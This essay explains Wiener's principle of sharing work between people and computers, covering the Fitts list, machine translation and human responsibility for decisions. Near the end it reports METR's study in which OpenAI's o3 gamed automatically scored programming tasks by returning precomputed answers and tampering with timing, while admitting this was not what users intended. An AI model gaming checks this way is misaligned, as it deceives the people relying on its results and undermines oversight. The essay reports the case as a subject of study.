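# Wiener's Principle of Dividing Tasks Between Humans and Computers

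## What Wiener wrote and what it asks for

Wiener's principle is a rule for sharing work between people and computers. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener stated it in his short book *God and Golem, Inc.* (MIT Press, 1964). "Render unto man the things which are man's," he wrote, "and unto the computer the things which are the computer's." He thought this was the intelligent policy wherever people and computers work on something together. He never listed which tasks belong to whom, so readers have to infer what the rule requires from the argument around it and from his other statements from those years.

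Wiener was born in 1894, had a Harvard doctorate at eighteen, and was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) from 1919 to 1960, according to the IEEE Computer Society's *Norbert Wiener*. During the Second World War, he and the engineer Julian Bigelow developed a radar-guided system for aiming anti-aircraft guns. His biographers Flo Conway and Jim Siegelman write in Technology and Society's *Reintroducing Wiener* that he learned about feedback from Bigelow in 1941. In feedback, a system measures the results of its actions and uses them to correct what it does next. Wiener also found feedback in nerves and muscles. His 1948 book *Cybernetics* gave its name to the study of control and communication in animals and machines.

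*God and Golem, Inc.* grew out of lectures at Yale in January 1962 and a seminar that summer at Royaumont, near Paris. In Jewish legend, a rabbi of Prague brought the golem, a clay figure, to life, and Wiener called the machine its modern counterpart. The book discusses machines that learn, machines that reproduce themselves, and the relations between machine and man. The sentence about which things are the computer's is part of the last topic.

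### The comparison behind the sentence

Wiener begins chapter VI by asking which functions people should assign to man and which to the machine. He first says that the machine is faster and more uniform, or at least that a good designer can make it so. A digital computer can do in a day what would take a team of human calculators a year (Wiener still calls these people "computers"), and it makes few blunders.

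Humans have more scope than computers, meaning a greater variety of possible actions, and Wiener tries to quantify the difference by comparing neurons with transistors. He assumes that a neuron in the brain's grey matter occupies about a millionth of a cubic millimetre, and the smallest transistor then on sale about one cubic millimetre. If one transistor does the job of one neuron, a computer equivalent to the brain would need a million times the brain's volume. It would be a hundred times as wide, filling a sphere about thirty feet across. Since nobody could pack the parts as closely as the brain does, Wiener thought a real machine of that power would need a fair-sized office building, if not a skyscraper.

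He concludes that such a large system must have some operational advantage over existing computers. This inference is weak because it treats a neuron as a switch, and the number of parts in a system is a poor guide to what they can do together. The figure was also becoming outdated when he published it. In *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, a U.S. News & World Report interview dated 24 February 1964, Wiener said that a machine once as big as the Empire State Building could now fit into a rather small room.

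The advantage Wiener names is the brain's ability to handle "vague ideas, as yet imperfectly defined," which does not depend on the arithmetic. Poets, novelists and painters work well with material that, according to Wiener, any computer would have to reject as formless. A computer needs someone to define the problem first because it is very nearly incapable of programming itself. Wiener limits this claim to "the mechanical computers of the present day", and the sentence about rendering to each its own follows directly.

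### Two attitudes Wiener rejects

Wiener says his policy is equally far from two other attitudes. One belongs to the gadget worshiper, a type of engineer or organizer he described in the previous chapter. The gadget worshiper is impatient with people because they are undependable and unpredictable, and admires machines for lacking human limits on speed and accuracy. Wiener says you can recognize him by the subordinates he picks, who are meek and industrious and have little initiative. To him, a machine is the ideal subordinate because it never talks back and needs no consideration.

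Wiener also suspected that the gadget worshiper wants to escape blame for a dangerous decision by placing it elsewhere, for instance on a device that nobody fully understands but that has "a presumed objectivity". He conceded that this motive was hard to establish in any concrete case. He compared it with shipwrecked sailors drawing lots to decide whom to eat first, and with loading some of a firing squad's rifles with blanks. In each case, people arrange matters so that no particular person has to take responsibility for the act.

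People with the other attitude see any mechanical aid to thought as blasphemy and a degradation of man. Wiener had spent much of the book arguing against them too. He complained of a taboo on mentioning living beings and machines together, and thought comparison with a machine wounded human pride even more than Darwin's comparison with an ape. Someone who observes the taboo cannot divide work sensibly, because doing so requires asking what machines do well. The gadget worshiper does ask, but counts only the qualities in which machines are better. Wiener wanted an independent study of systems with both human and mechanical elements, free of bias for or against the machine, and believed it was already under way.

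### Reading by ability and reading by right

Few later writers have quoted the sentence, so it has no tradition of interpretation. The psychologist Neville Moray quoted it, slightly inaccurately, in *God and Golem Inc*, his review of the 1965 British edition, and called it Wiener's own epitaph. The publisher's summary on Penguin Random House's *God & Golem, Inc* page presents it as something the author "warns" and describes the concern as ethical. Other readers have chosen different passages. Nemenyi (2023), in *Robot Makes Free*, opens with Wiener's line that the future will be no comfortable hammock, and The Marginalian (2019) chose his remarks on telling good from evil. Braiterman (2012), in *Cybernetics (God and Golem)*, retells the argument about vagueness and gadget worshipers but omits the sentence.

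Wiener's text supports two readings of the principle. In the first, each task goes to whichever does it better, the person or the computer. In the second, some things belong to people no matter how able the computer is, including the purposes of the work and the responsibility for it. These are called here the reading by ability and the reading by right, though the names are not Wiener's.

The structure of chapter VI supports the reading that tasks should be divided by ability. Wiener asks which tasks should go to humans and which to computers, lists the strengths of each, and bases his policy on those strengths. He could also imagine a translating machine that had learned enough from its human teacher to work almost without one, which suggests that he did not think translation should be reserved for humans.

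The reading by right rests on a clause in which Wiener writes that any sensible man would consider human purposes "paramount" in relations between man and machine. He introduces it with the words "apart from the fact that", before turning to complexity and crediting the brain with greater scope. So the priority of human purposes is separate from the comparison of abilities, and a better computer would not overturn it. Wiener does not argue for this priority here, but assumes that sensible people agree.

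Wiener's remarks about the gadget worshiper offer more of an argument. He objects to people who hand decisions to machines to escape blame, not only to giving machines work they do badly. Better machines would fix the bad work, but they would also make it easier to escape blame this way.

The biblical form of the sentence partly supports the same reading. Wiener is adapting Jesus's saying in Matthew 22:21, "Render unto Caesar the things which are Caesar's" (as worded in SermonIndex's *Cesar and God*), and to God the things that are God's. According to the magazine America, opponents had asked Jesus about paying tax to Rome, and either a yes or a no would have lost him support. He told them to give Caesar the thing that bore Caesar's face, but didn't spell out what belonged to Caesar and what to God. The saying is about ownership, not skill, and Wiener's version also names two owners without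 listing what belongs to each. The parallel fits the computer half of his sentence less well. Caesar could claim his coin, but nothing in Wiener's book suggests that a computer has a claim to anything, so tasks belong to it only in the sense that it does them well.

In 1964 the two readings usually led to the same division of work. Deciding what a project is for means working with half-formed ideas, which computers handled badly, so a manager who assigned tasks by ability alone would still have left that decision to people. The readings lead to different divisions once computers become good at work that Wiener kept for people.

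### The artificial hand

Wiener gives several examples of mixed systems: artificial limbs, translation, medical diagnosis, the development of inventions, and weapons together with the tactics for using them. He describes the engineering of the artificial hand in the most detail, and he belonged to a group that worked on such devices.

Suppose a man has lost a hand at the wrist. Most of the muscles that moved the hand and fingers are still intact in his forearm. When he tries to close the missing hand, they contract and produce small electrical effects called action potentials. Electrodes pick these up, and transistor circuits amplify and combine them to control electric motors in the artificial hand. The man supplies the command, and the battery-powered motors supply the force. He has little to relearn, because the nerve signal that used to tighten the muscle now drives the motor. Wiener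 reports that Russian engineers had already built such hands and that some amputees had gone back to effective work with them.

Such a hand cannot feel, so Wiener proposed putting pressure gauges in the artificial fingers. The gauges would send signals through a circuit to vibrators on the skin of the stump, and the wearer would learn to treat the vibration as touch. This closes the feedback loop through the person, who can then tell how hard the hand is gripping and adjust the grip. Conway and Siegelman trace later artificial limbs back to Wiener's prototype, the "Boston Arm".

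Wiener extended the idea to parts that people never had, such as a ship's propeller, which he likened to a dolphin's flukes. The artificial hand is an easy case for his principle. The motor is better at supplying force and the wearer is the one who wants to pick something up, so dividing the task by ability gives the same result as dividing it by who has the right to decide. Translation and diagnosis are harder cases because the machine takes over part of the judgement.

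### Wiener's 1964 interview and Licklider's division

In the February interview, which appeared less than a month before his death on 18 March, Wiener restated the comparison more plainly. He told U.S. News & World Report that the computer is extremely good at working rapidly on "well-presented data", but does not compare with a person in handling data "that haven't yet jelled". Asked what computers could do better than people, he mentioned bookkeeping and selling tickets. He would not say that intuition was impossible for a computer, but he said that it had much less of it than a person, and that it wasn't economical to make computers do what people did so much better. Here he divides tasks by ability, but also considers cost. He also thought that people used computers intelligently in about 10 per cent of cases, because it takes intelligence to know what to give the machine.

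Wiener expected machines to take many more jobs, and said that much of the work people did "really is done better by computers". The market had already stopped paying for human muscle, since the energy a man could generate in a day would no longer buy his food. He concluded that "we can no longer value a man by the jobs he does" and must value him as a man. He accepted that dividing work by ability may leave some people with little to sell, but rejected the idea that this makes them worth less. He proposed no policy beyond saying that society must give people their proper place in the world.

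Four years earlier, the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider had worked out a much more detailed division in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). He started from a record he had kept of his working hours in 1957. About 85 per cent of his "thinking" time was spent getting into a position to think. He once spent several hours converting six sets of speech measurements into comparable form, after which it took him only a few seconds to see what they showed. He admitted that a sample of one was inadequate, but the record suggested to him that most of what passes for technical thinking is clerical work that a machine could do better.

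In the partnership Licklider foresaw, people set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria and judge the results. They also handle the very unlikely situations that do arise. The computer turns hypotheses into models and tests them against data, runs simulations, plots graphs and does the other routine work between decisions. Licklider contrasted this with systems whose designers had aimed for full automation but fallen short, leaving the operators mainly with the tasks that had proved infeasible to automate.

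The human column of this table looks much like Wiener's, with purposes at the top. Wiener set no time limit on the priority of human purposes, but Licklider did. He wrote that people will set the goals "at least in the early years". He conceded that machines alone would probably dominate thinking in the distant future, and he defended the partnership as the best arrangement until then. An Air Force study group had estimated that machines would not do much militarily significant thinking alone until 1980, which would leave roughly fifteen years to use the partnership. Licklider said the fifteen might be ten or 500.

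### Reconsidering the division

Wiener expected the boundary between human and machine abilities to move. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) sorted game-playing machines by level. A machine at the lowest level scores each possible move using fixed weights for things like pieces won or squares controlled. A machine one level up reviews past games and changes its weights to match those that won. Checkers programs of this type could beat the person who had programmed them after 10 to 20 hours of play and training. Higher levels involve further questions, such as how far back the record is still worth consulting, and Wiener saw no definite limit to the level machines could reach. He thought that for a long time there would always be some level at which the brain was better, "even though this level may shift upwards and upwards."

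It follows, as Wiener concluded in the book, that no division of work by ability can be final. He wrote that people must face "again and again" the problem of how to combine the machine with the intelligence of the translator, the doctor or the inventor, because nobody in any one period is wise enough to settle it for later ones. He applied the same thought to society at large, where he considered rigidity of any kind deadly. Adam Smith and Marx had both written for earlier stages of industry, he argued, so a country that fixed either man's ideas in place would be regulating itself by conditions that had passed.

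Under the reading by ability, this demand means that each review may move tasks from people to computers, and Wiener offers no guarantee that the movement will stop. Under the reading by right, people still decide the purposes, but Wiener wanted them to re-examine those purposes as well as their methods. An aim that suited one generation, such as having as many children as possible when most died young, could endanger the next.

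## Assigning work by comparing abilities

Engineers use a procedure called function allocation for the kind of review Wiener wanted. They break a job into functions, which may be as small as watching a dial or as large as making a decision, and compare how well a person and a machine do each one. They assign each function to whichever does it better, and repeat the process when abilities change.

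*Automation in Organizations* (Dieterly, 1981), a paper from NASA's Ames Research Center, describes how McDonnell Douglas compared abilities to assign work on the F-18 fighter. The company's analysts started from the missions the aircraft would fly and gave each function to the pilot, the machine or both together. They treated routine, memorized and precisely timed operations as obvious candidates for automation. For example, they had the machine align the inertial navigation system before take-off on an escort mission, to spare the pilot work during a scramble. Because this choice depended on the pilot's workload, comparing abilities did not settle every assignment.

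Dieterly thought designers were too ready to start from the existing division of work between people and machines, because repeating it is easier than analysing the job afresh. He also pointed out that automation removes some functions, changes others and adds new ones. If a head-up display, which puts flight information in the pilot's line of sight, leaves out something the pilot needs, the pilot has to divide attention between the display and the old instruments and ends up with more work than before. Engineers therefore have to redo the list of functions after they automate, even if nobody has invented a better machine. *Function allocation in complex systems* (2013) similarly recommends an explicit allocation stage early in the design, supported by evidence and revised repeatedly.

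### The Fitts list

The best-known comparison of people and machines comes from a study of air traffic control. Paul Fitts of Ohio State University led a group of ten psychologists planning research for the US Air Navigation Development Board. In *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System*, Fitts, Henneman and colleagues (1951) tried to say in general which tasks people do better than machines and which they do worse. Their summary lists six abilities for people and five for machines.

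| People surpassed the machines of 1951 at | The machines of 1951 surpassed people at |
|---|---|
| Detecting very small amounts of light or sound | Responding quickly, and applying great force smoothly and precisely |
| Perceiving patterns of light or sound | Doing repetitive, routine tasks |
| Improvising and using flexible procedures | Storing information briefly, then erasing it completely |
| Storing a great deal for long periods and recalling what is relevant | Reasoning deductively, including calculation |
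| Reasoning inductively | Doing many different things at once |
| Exercising judgement | |

The group had measurements for some entries. The eye can detect the flare of a match fifteen miles away on a dark night. Pilots who had been blindfolded and disoriented took an average of 1.55 seconds to start levelling the aircraft once they could see their instruments, and an automatic pilot would have responded much faster. The group had no measurements for judgement, only a description of how an experienced controller responds to an unfamiliar emergency by drawing on similar cases.

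Fitts and colleagues qualified their list by writing that nobody could foresee what machines might do in future, and that the best mix of people and machines also depends on what each costs. They wanted human tasks to be active and interesting, because people who watch a machine for long periods with little to do become bored and inattentive, and sometimes fall asleep. For safety, they suggested that machines should monitor people, the reverse of the usual arrangement.

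Machines have since taken over much of what the 1951 list assigned to humans. Computers store more than any person can remember and retrieve it faster. They recognize faces and speech, and they find general rules in masses of data, which is what the group meant by inductive reasoning. Applying the list literally today would give people a good deal of work that machines do better.

Nehemiah Jordan raised a different objection in 1963. He accepted the facts in the list but rejected the comparison between people and machines. He argued that to make the comparison, an engineer has to describe a person's work in terms that also fit a machine. Once that description is exact enough, someone can build a machine to do the work, so the comparison always ends in replacing the person with a machine. Jordan thought people and machines were complementary because people are flexible but inconsistent, while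 machines are consistent but inflexible. He concluded that a designer should ask how the two can work together on a task.

The list still has defenders, who treat it as a theory of which functions end up automated. As such a theory it has held up well, since machines in aircraft and factories took over the routine work first, while people kept diagnosis and planning. The defenders add that the list is simple enough for engineers to use, and that an engineer cannot decide whether to automate a particular function just by calling people and machines complementary. They also deny that the list reduces people to machines, since nobody in 1951 could describe half of the abilities on it mechanically.

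That last reply is weaker than it looks. Fitts himself observed in 1962 that if psychologists understood how a person performs a function, engineers could in principle build something to perform it. On this view, people keep an advantage only in functions that psychologists can't yet explain, so the list of human advantages shrinks as explanations arrive. Machine learning has shortened it faster still, because engineers can now train a machine to do a task that nobody has explained. Jordan's account of what people and machines each lack also needs revising, because machines are no longer inflexible.

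### Translation from 1947 to 1980

Translation shows how such a comparison changes over time, and Wiener took part in the argument almost from the start. The letters between Weaver and Wiener (1947) begin on 4 March, when Warren Weaver, a mathematician at the Rockefeller Foundation, asked whether a computer could translate. UNESCO had told him how large its translation problem was. He would have accepted translations of only scientific texts, in inelegant but intelligible prose. He had also guessed that codebreakers now had methods that worked even when they did not know the message's language, and he suggested that a Russian article might be English in a strange code.

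Wiener replied on 30 April that the boundaries of words in different languages were too vague, and their emotional and international connotations too extensive, for any mechanical translation scheme to be very hopeful. He thought even Basic English, a simplified form with a small vocabulary, did not help much, because it used words like "get" for far more meanings than usual. Weaver answered on 9 May that a vocabulary of 2,000 words, with every two-word combination counted as a single word, would have four million entries, which he thought a modern computer could manage.

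Four million word pairs would not have captured the connotations that worried Wiener. But Weaver had seen that a machine might translate adequately by using a very large record of how words combine, without anyone first defining them. Much of the later translation software worked this way.

*The Present Status of Automatic Translation of Languages* (Bar-Hillel, 1960) estimated that by the end of 1958 between 200 and 250 people were working full-time on machine translation, at a cost of about three million dollars a year. The Israeli philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel believed that in 1952 he had been the only person in the world spending more than half his time on the subject. He now argued that fully automatic translation as good as an experienced translator's was unattainable, "not only in the near future but altogether". His example was a short story in which little John finds his toy box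 in the pen. A human reader understands "pen" as a playpen from knowing how big toy boxes are, not from the grammar. Bar-Hillel did not believe a program could have the necessary knowledge of the world.

Anyone who wanted high-quality translation would therefore need a partnership between a machine and a post-editor, a human translator who corrects the machine's draft. Bar-Hillel described the possible divisions of labour as a continuum and said the main problem was to find the best region on it. He expected machines to take on more of the work as computer time became cheaper and human time more expensive, but saw no good reason to think they would eventually do all of it.

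He also showed that the work could be divided finely, and that human help was sometimes best used on a trivial task. A program has to determine whether a full stop ends a sentence or does something else, such as marking an abbreviation, which might be complex and costly. A keypunch operator with minimal knowledge of the language could mark the difference while typing in the text.

Bar-Hillel warned most sharply against translations whose good grammar would hide their errors. Some groups planned to print the most likely translation of each doubtful word and accept smooth text that was right about 95 per cent of the time. He thought this dangerous because a reader might act on a wrong translation without suspecting anything. He preferred rough output that showed the alternatives and let the post-editor choose.

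Dividing translation between machines and human editors worked badly at first. In 1962 the machine translation project at Georgetown University tried post-editing, in which a person corrects the machine's output. This took slightly longer than ordinary human translation and cost more. In 1966 a committee advising the US government recommended spending less on fully automatic translation and more on tools to help translators.

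By 1964, Wiener had come to favor his own form of partnership between humans and machines in translation. He thought a machine that learns was the most promising translator, but it would need a criterion of success like the one provided by the rules of a game. For a translation, the criterion is that its readers should get the same impression as readers of the original. Wiener did not expect linguists to reduce this to formal rules in the predictable future, so a person would have to apply it. He proposed that an expert translator teach the machine through exercises, as a schoolteacher teaches pupils. The machine could also offer many versions of a sentence, and the expert would choose the one that best fitted the sense.

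Wiener suggested a minimum test for machine translation in which one machine translates an English text into Danish and a second, independent machine translates the Danish back into English. Someone who knows English then judges whether the result is recognizably equivalent to the original. Wiener called the test necessary but not sufficient. If the first machine left an awkward English phrase untranslated and the second passed it through unchanged, the phrase would come back intact, even though a Danish reader could not understand it.

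Wiener thought such a machine might one day need its teacher only for "a refresher course now and then", but in the next paragraph he wrote that the translation office would still need an expert linguist whose ability and judgement people could trust. These statements are consistent if the linguist has two jobs. A good enough machine can take over the teaching and choosing, but the linguist is still needed to vouch for a translation on which a serious decision depends. Wiener thought that in such cases even a small chance of error could do disproportionate harm.

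In *The Proper Place of Men and Machines in Language Translation* (1980), Martin Kay, a computational linguist at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto, wanted a different division of work, in which computers took over only what was mechanical and routine. He complained that government translation offices had automated the step they understood least, while people still corrected the results with coloured pencils and retyped them.

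Kay's alternative was a "translator's amanuensis", a word processor that showed the original in one window and the translation in another. It would look up words, store the translator's rendering of a technical term, and change every linked use of the term at once. Later it might translate a passage on request, pausing to prompt the translator about pronouns or anything else they had specified. Kay wanted to add only functions the machine could already perform reliably, and to keep the translator in control throughout.

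Kay's main argument concerned the time spent checking. If a program translates 90 per cent of pronouns correctly but cannot flag the wrong ones, a human checker must examine them all. Finding a mistake takes much longer than fixing it, so the program saves almost no time. Kay concluded that it hardly mattered whether the program was right 50 per cent of the time or 99. Partial accuracy becomes useful only when the program can flag its doubtful cases. Errors also compound. If a passage contains seven decisions and each has a 0.9 probability of being right, the chance that all seven are right is 0.9⁷, or about 48 per cent.

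### Which reasons for keeping the translator remain

As late as 2014, Google Translate got Bar-Hillel's sentence about the pen wrong in many pairs of languages. The large language models that people now use for translation get it right. They work on whole documents, so they can use a remark several pages back to work out what a pronoun refers to. Their translations between widely written languages are fluent and usually accurate. Bar-Hillel was wrong that no machine could ever translate his sentence correctly, as was Wiener in expecting in 1947 that vague word boundaries and connotations would prevent machine translation.

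Kay's reason has also proved wrong. He argued that adequate engineering was impossible without adequate science. Linguists still have no complete theory of how a translator understands a text, but engineers worked around this by training machines on enormous collections of writing. Wiener's idea of a machine that learns from human examples was closer to what happened, although he pictured one expert setting exercises, and the machines learned mostly from text that people had written or translated for other purposes.

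Bar-Hillel's warning about errors in smooth translations has become more pressing. A fluent draft doesn't put readers on guard as a clumsy one does, and the people who most need a translation usually cannot check it against the original. Machine translation is also less reliable for languages with little written text to learn from, so a division of labour that suits French and English may not suit these languages.

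Greater accuracy changes Kay's argument about checking. Take a document that contains 1,000 decisions of the kind he described. At 90 per cent accuracy, a checker who examines every decision finds about 100 mistakes. At 99.9 per cent, the checker does the same work to find about one. The job also becomes the long, uneventful watch that Fitts and colleagues thought people did badly. Checking is then no longer worthwhile for a hotel review, but it may still be worthwhile for a contract or the instructions on a medicine, even to find one mistake in 1,000 decisions, provided the checker can stay alert enough to catch it.

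The case for keeping a human translator depends less and less on the person translating better than a machine, and more on how much harm an error would do and whether somebody must answer for the text. The first of these reasons still fits the reading of Wiener's principle that assigns work by ability, because it would disappear if a machine could check translations more reliably than a person. The second fits the reading that assigns work by right.

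### When the computer is better at everything

If each function goes to whoever does it better, people have nothing left to do once the computer is better at all of them. The economic concept of comparative advantage gives a reason to keep sharing the work even then. A worker has a comparative advantage in a task if they would give up less other work to do it than the other worker would.

In an invented translation office, a computer can draft 100 pages or check 50 in an hour, while a person can draft 2 or check 10. The computer is fifty times as fast at drafting but only five times as fast at checking. In the time it takes to check one page, the computer could draft two pages and the person only a fifth of a page, so the person should do the checking.

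The gain can be measured in finished pages, which are pages both drafted and checked. Working alone, the computer takes a hundredth of an hour to draft a page and a fiftieth to check it, so it finishes about 33 pages an hour. If the person checks 10 pages in an hour, the computer can draft 40 and check the other 30, and the office finishes 40. If the person drafts 2 pages instead, the office finishes only 34. Dividing the work by comparative advantage therefore adds nearly seven pages an hour to what the computer finishes alone, even though the person is slower at both tasks.

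The person may still be unable to earn a living this way. The computer could check the same 10 pages in 12 minutes, so the office has no reason to pay more for an hour of the person's work than 12 minutes of computer time would cost. If computer time costs 100 dollars an hour, that limit is 20 dollars. If the price falls to 5 dollars an hour, the limit falls to 1 dollar. Comparative advantage identifies the task a person should do, but it does not guarantee a minimum level of pay. Wiener had already made this point about human muscle.

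The limit rests on two assumptions. The first is that the office can buy more computer time at the going price. While computers are scarce, each minute of computer time the person frees is valuable, which makes the person's work valuable too. The second is that 12 minutes of the computer's checking can replace an hour of the person's. If the person catches errors that the computer misses, or if the client wants a human to be responsible for the text, it can't, and the price of computer time no longer limits what the person's hour is worth.

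## Stating the purpose and keeping the power to correct it

Dividing a job well between people and computers does no good if the job has the wrong aim. If the owner of a translation office tells its computer to produce as many pages as possible, a better division of labour will only produce more pages that nobody needs. A human translator might question the order, but Wiener expected a machine to carry it out, and he thought faster machines would make such mistakes more harmful.

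Wiener made this argument in his 1960 article in *Science* and again in *God and Golem, Inc.*, in the chapter just before his advice on dividing work. In both, he warned of a misstated purpose, a goal given to a machine that differs from what its users want.

### The monkey's paw and the war game

Wiener explained the danger with "The Monkey's Paw", a horror story by the English writer W. W. Jacobs. A sergeant-major back from India shows a family a dried monkey's paw that grants three wishes to each of three owners. The first owner's last wish was for death, and the sergeant-major will not describe his own wishes. He is about to burn the paw when the father rescues it and wishes for £200. Soon a man from the factory where the son works tells the parents that their son has died in an accident at work. The company accepts no responsibility but offers them £200 in sympathy. They wish for their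 son back, and when something knocks at the door that night, they use the last wish to send it away.

The father got exactly what he asked for. It had not occurred to him to say that his son must survive. Wiener expected automation, especially with machines that learn, to carry out requests as literally as magic does. A learning machine, such as the checkers program, adjusts itself to raise a score, so anything the score leaves out has no influence on what the machine learns.

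His most serious example was nuclear war. He suspected that the United States and the Soviet Union were considering using learning machines to decide when to launch their weapons. Such a machine learns from experience, but Wiener pointed out that getting enough experience from real nuclear war would probably wipe out humanity. Its designers would have to train it on a war game instead, with rules for who wins. If those rules left out national survival, the machine might find a policy that won the game but destroyed the country.

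Wiener thought such an omission might sometimes be deliberate. Nobody knew how much damage a nuclear war would do, and people who guessed low could pass for patriots. The armed services and the missile companies also had reason to prefer low guesses, since a war that destroyed everyone would leave them without a purpose or a market. He suggested to U.S. News & World Report that the machines would be better used to work out what would happen if someone pushed the button in many different circumstances, so that people would know when not to push it.

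### How speed removes the chance to correct

People rarely state a whole purpose in advance, and they usually manage without it because they work by feedback. They start with a rough idea, do part of the work, compare the result with what they hoped for by then, and change course if necessary. They often remember a condition only when they are about to break it. If the father in the story had been able to watch his wish being carried out, he would have called it off before his son died.

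In this kind of work, the feedback passes through a person. Wiener asked what happens when engineers build the feedback into a machine that nobody can inspect until it has finished. The machine still corrects itself, but only towards the goal they gave it. The engineers therefore have to foresee every step at the start, whereas a person could look a little way ahead and reconsider when difficulties arose.

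Wiener illustrated this with a bottle factory whose owner has programmed it for maximum productivity. The unsaleable bottles bankrupt him before he learns that production should have stopped six months earlier. If the factory makes 2,000 more bottles a day than it can sell, an owner who checks the warehouse after 30 days finds 60,000 surplus bottles, and one who waits 180 days finds 360,000. If a new machine produces the surplus ten times as fast, there are already 600,000 after 30 days. The damage depends on the machine's speed multiplied by the delay before someone corrects it, so faster machines need more frequent checks.

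An off switch is not enough either, because an operator who does not know what the machine is doing cannot tell when to switch it off. Wiener compared the operator of a fast machine to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles are sound but who cannot stand because the body no longer senses its own position. He conceded that people might eventually understand any machine they could build, but he worried that they would understand it only after it had finished, too late for their criticism to change anything.

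In the book, Wiener wrote that he would hate to ride on the first trial of a car steered by photoelectric cells unless it had a handle for taking over when he saw a tree ahead. The handle would help only if he saw the tree in time to turn. It would not save the driver he had described in the 1960 article, who hits a wall before he can react.

Engineers had another answer, the failsafe device, which makes a machine fail harmlessly. A pump that is going to break down, for instance, should empty itself rather than explode. Wiener thought such devices were useful but insufficient, because designers can build them only against dangers that somebody has already recognized. A passenger with a handle can also respond to dangers that nobody anticipated. This reason for keeping the handle depends on human ability, so it would weaken if machines became better than people at noticing unexpected dangers.

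### Samuel's reply

Arthur Samuel, the IBM engineer who wrote the checkers program, replied to Wiener in *Science* in September 1960. In the extract in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he writes that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and puts out only what has been put in, unless it malfunctions. He says that any intentions it seems to have are the programmer's, or subsidiary ones derived from those by the programmer's rules.

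Wiener's argument does not depend on the machine having a will of its own, which Samuel rightly denied. The monkey's paw is dangerous because it only carries out the wish. Years later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, Samuel (1981) himself quoted a paper from the early 1950s in which Wiener said that the dangers of machines came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings", not from any independent will.

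Wiener and Samuel disagreed about what it means to put something into a machine. A programmer puts in rules but may not know all their consequences, and nobody has inspected the subsidiary intentions that Samuel mentioned. Wiener used Samuel's checkers program as an example. If Samuel had foreseen every habit it would acquire, he should have had no trouble beating it, yet it beat him rather consistently for a considerable period. Samuel was no checkers expert, and he could win again after some instruction and practice.

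A fault in the instructions can do harm even when the computer does not learn. Weizenbaum's *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972) reports that a programming error destroyed 117 high-altitude weather balloons at once in September 1971. Samuel could fairly have said that the computer had followed its program.

In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), the AI evaluation organization METR measured a more recent case of a misstated purpose. It gave OpenAI's model o3 a set of automatically scored programming tasks. On one task, which was to write a fast program for a calculation, o3 instead returned the answer that the scoring program had already computed and interfered with the timing. METR found tricks of this kind in about 30 per cent of o3's runs on that set of tasks, where the model could see how the scoring worked, and in below 1 per cent of runs on another set, where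 it generally could not.

METR also asked o3 ten times whether this behaviour matched the user's intentions, and it answered no every time. Unlike Wiener's literal-minded machine, which has no information about what its users meant, o3 could report that they meant something else, but it pursued the score anyway. A fuller statement of the purpose would therefore not have been enough, because training also has to make the model act in line with its own answers about what users intend.

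Samuel never accepted Wiener's warning. In the abstract of *Artificial Intelligence*, Samuel (1962) called artificial intelligence no threat to man and said that some perplexing problems should "in all justice" go to machines. In his 1981 comments, he described Wiener's later concern as almost paranoid and Wiener's fears as largely unjustified. Computers had done a great deal of good by then, as Samuel said. But few organizations had trusted a learning machine with an important decision, so the record up to 1981 was a poor test of Wiener's fears.

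### Tasks withheld whatever the computer's ability

Even if the purpose is stated correctly, there is still the question of who is responsible for the decision. Under the reading by right, that question matters however accurate the machine is. Besides the gadget worshiper, Wiener's examples of people trying to escape blame included Adolf Eichmann, who said at his trial that he had followed orders, and the official who would push the button in the next atomic war.

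Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, explained how responsibility could disappear without anyone trying to escape it. In his 1972 article, he quoted Wiener's warning about criticism that comes too late and said it had already come true. Teams of programmers spend years building a large military or government system, and most of them have moved on by the time it is in use. No single person or small group then understands how it works. Its users make decisions by rules that nobody knows explicitly, and nobody can change the system much without the risk of breaking it.

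Weizenbaum contrasted these large systems with Mathlab, a mathematics program based on explicit theories. Program errors aside, someone who doubts one of Mathlab's results can dispute the theory behind it. The large systems were patchworks with no such theory and, in effect, no author. Weizenbaum's father used to settle arguments by saying "it is written", but Weizenbaum could read the text, imagine the person who wrote it, and disagree. He could not do that with a Pentagon computer system, and concluded that no human was still responsible for its output.

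Weizenbaum went further in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). Ten years earlier he had published ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist, largely by turning the user's statements into questions. It disturbed him that some psychiatrists saw it as the beginning of automated treatment. He argued that people should set limits on what they ask computers to do, a theme that *The Limits of Computation* traces to his experience with ELIZA. He allowed that a computer might sometimes reach the correct decision in a court or a clinic, but objected that it would do so on a basis no human being should accept, because it had not lived a human life.

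The Stanford computer scientist Bruce Buchanan condensed the argument into three steps in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976). The first is that people must not cause others to be treated as less than whole persons. The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because some human experience cannot be put into language. The third concludes that it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding and empathy.

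The second step is a claim about ability, so if the argument rests on it, a computer that did understand people could be given the work. To hold regardless of what computers can do, the argument must rest on the first step and add that only a person can treat someone as a whole person. Buchanan thought the first step was hard to apply because people sometimes want to be anonymous, such as when they vote. He also objected to Weizenbaum's advice to renounce research with irreversible and partly unforeseeable side effects, because almost any research worth applying might have them.

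Buchanan preferred Wiener's policy, quoting the sentence about rendering to man and computer what belongs to each. He found it more constructive because it puts the computer in the hands of the person solving the problem. He also drew from Weizenbaum's book the test that a competent manager understands the basis for a program's decisions and is able and willing to override them. Programmers then had to consider how much information a program must give a manager before the manager can accept responsibility for its output. This question is harder with today's large models because even their makers can only partly trace how they reach an answer.

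Withholding a task from a more reliable machine can also lead to deaths. Fighter pilots sometimes lose consciousness in hard turns. Since 2014 the US Air Force has fitted F-16s with a system that takes over the controls when it calculates that the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The Air Force credits the system with saving at least ten pilots, who would probably have died under a rule that only a human may fly the aircraft.

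The harm from excluding a machine can be just as real when it is harder to see. Suppose doctors miss 5 per cent of cases of a treatable cancer and a machine misses 3 per cent. Among 10,000 patients with the disease, relying on doctors instead of the machine means 200 more missed cases. Anyone who wants to reserve diagnosis for doctors has to explain how those 200 people benefit in return.

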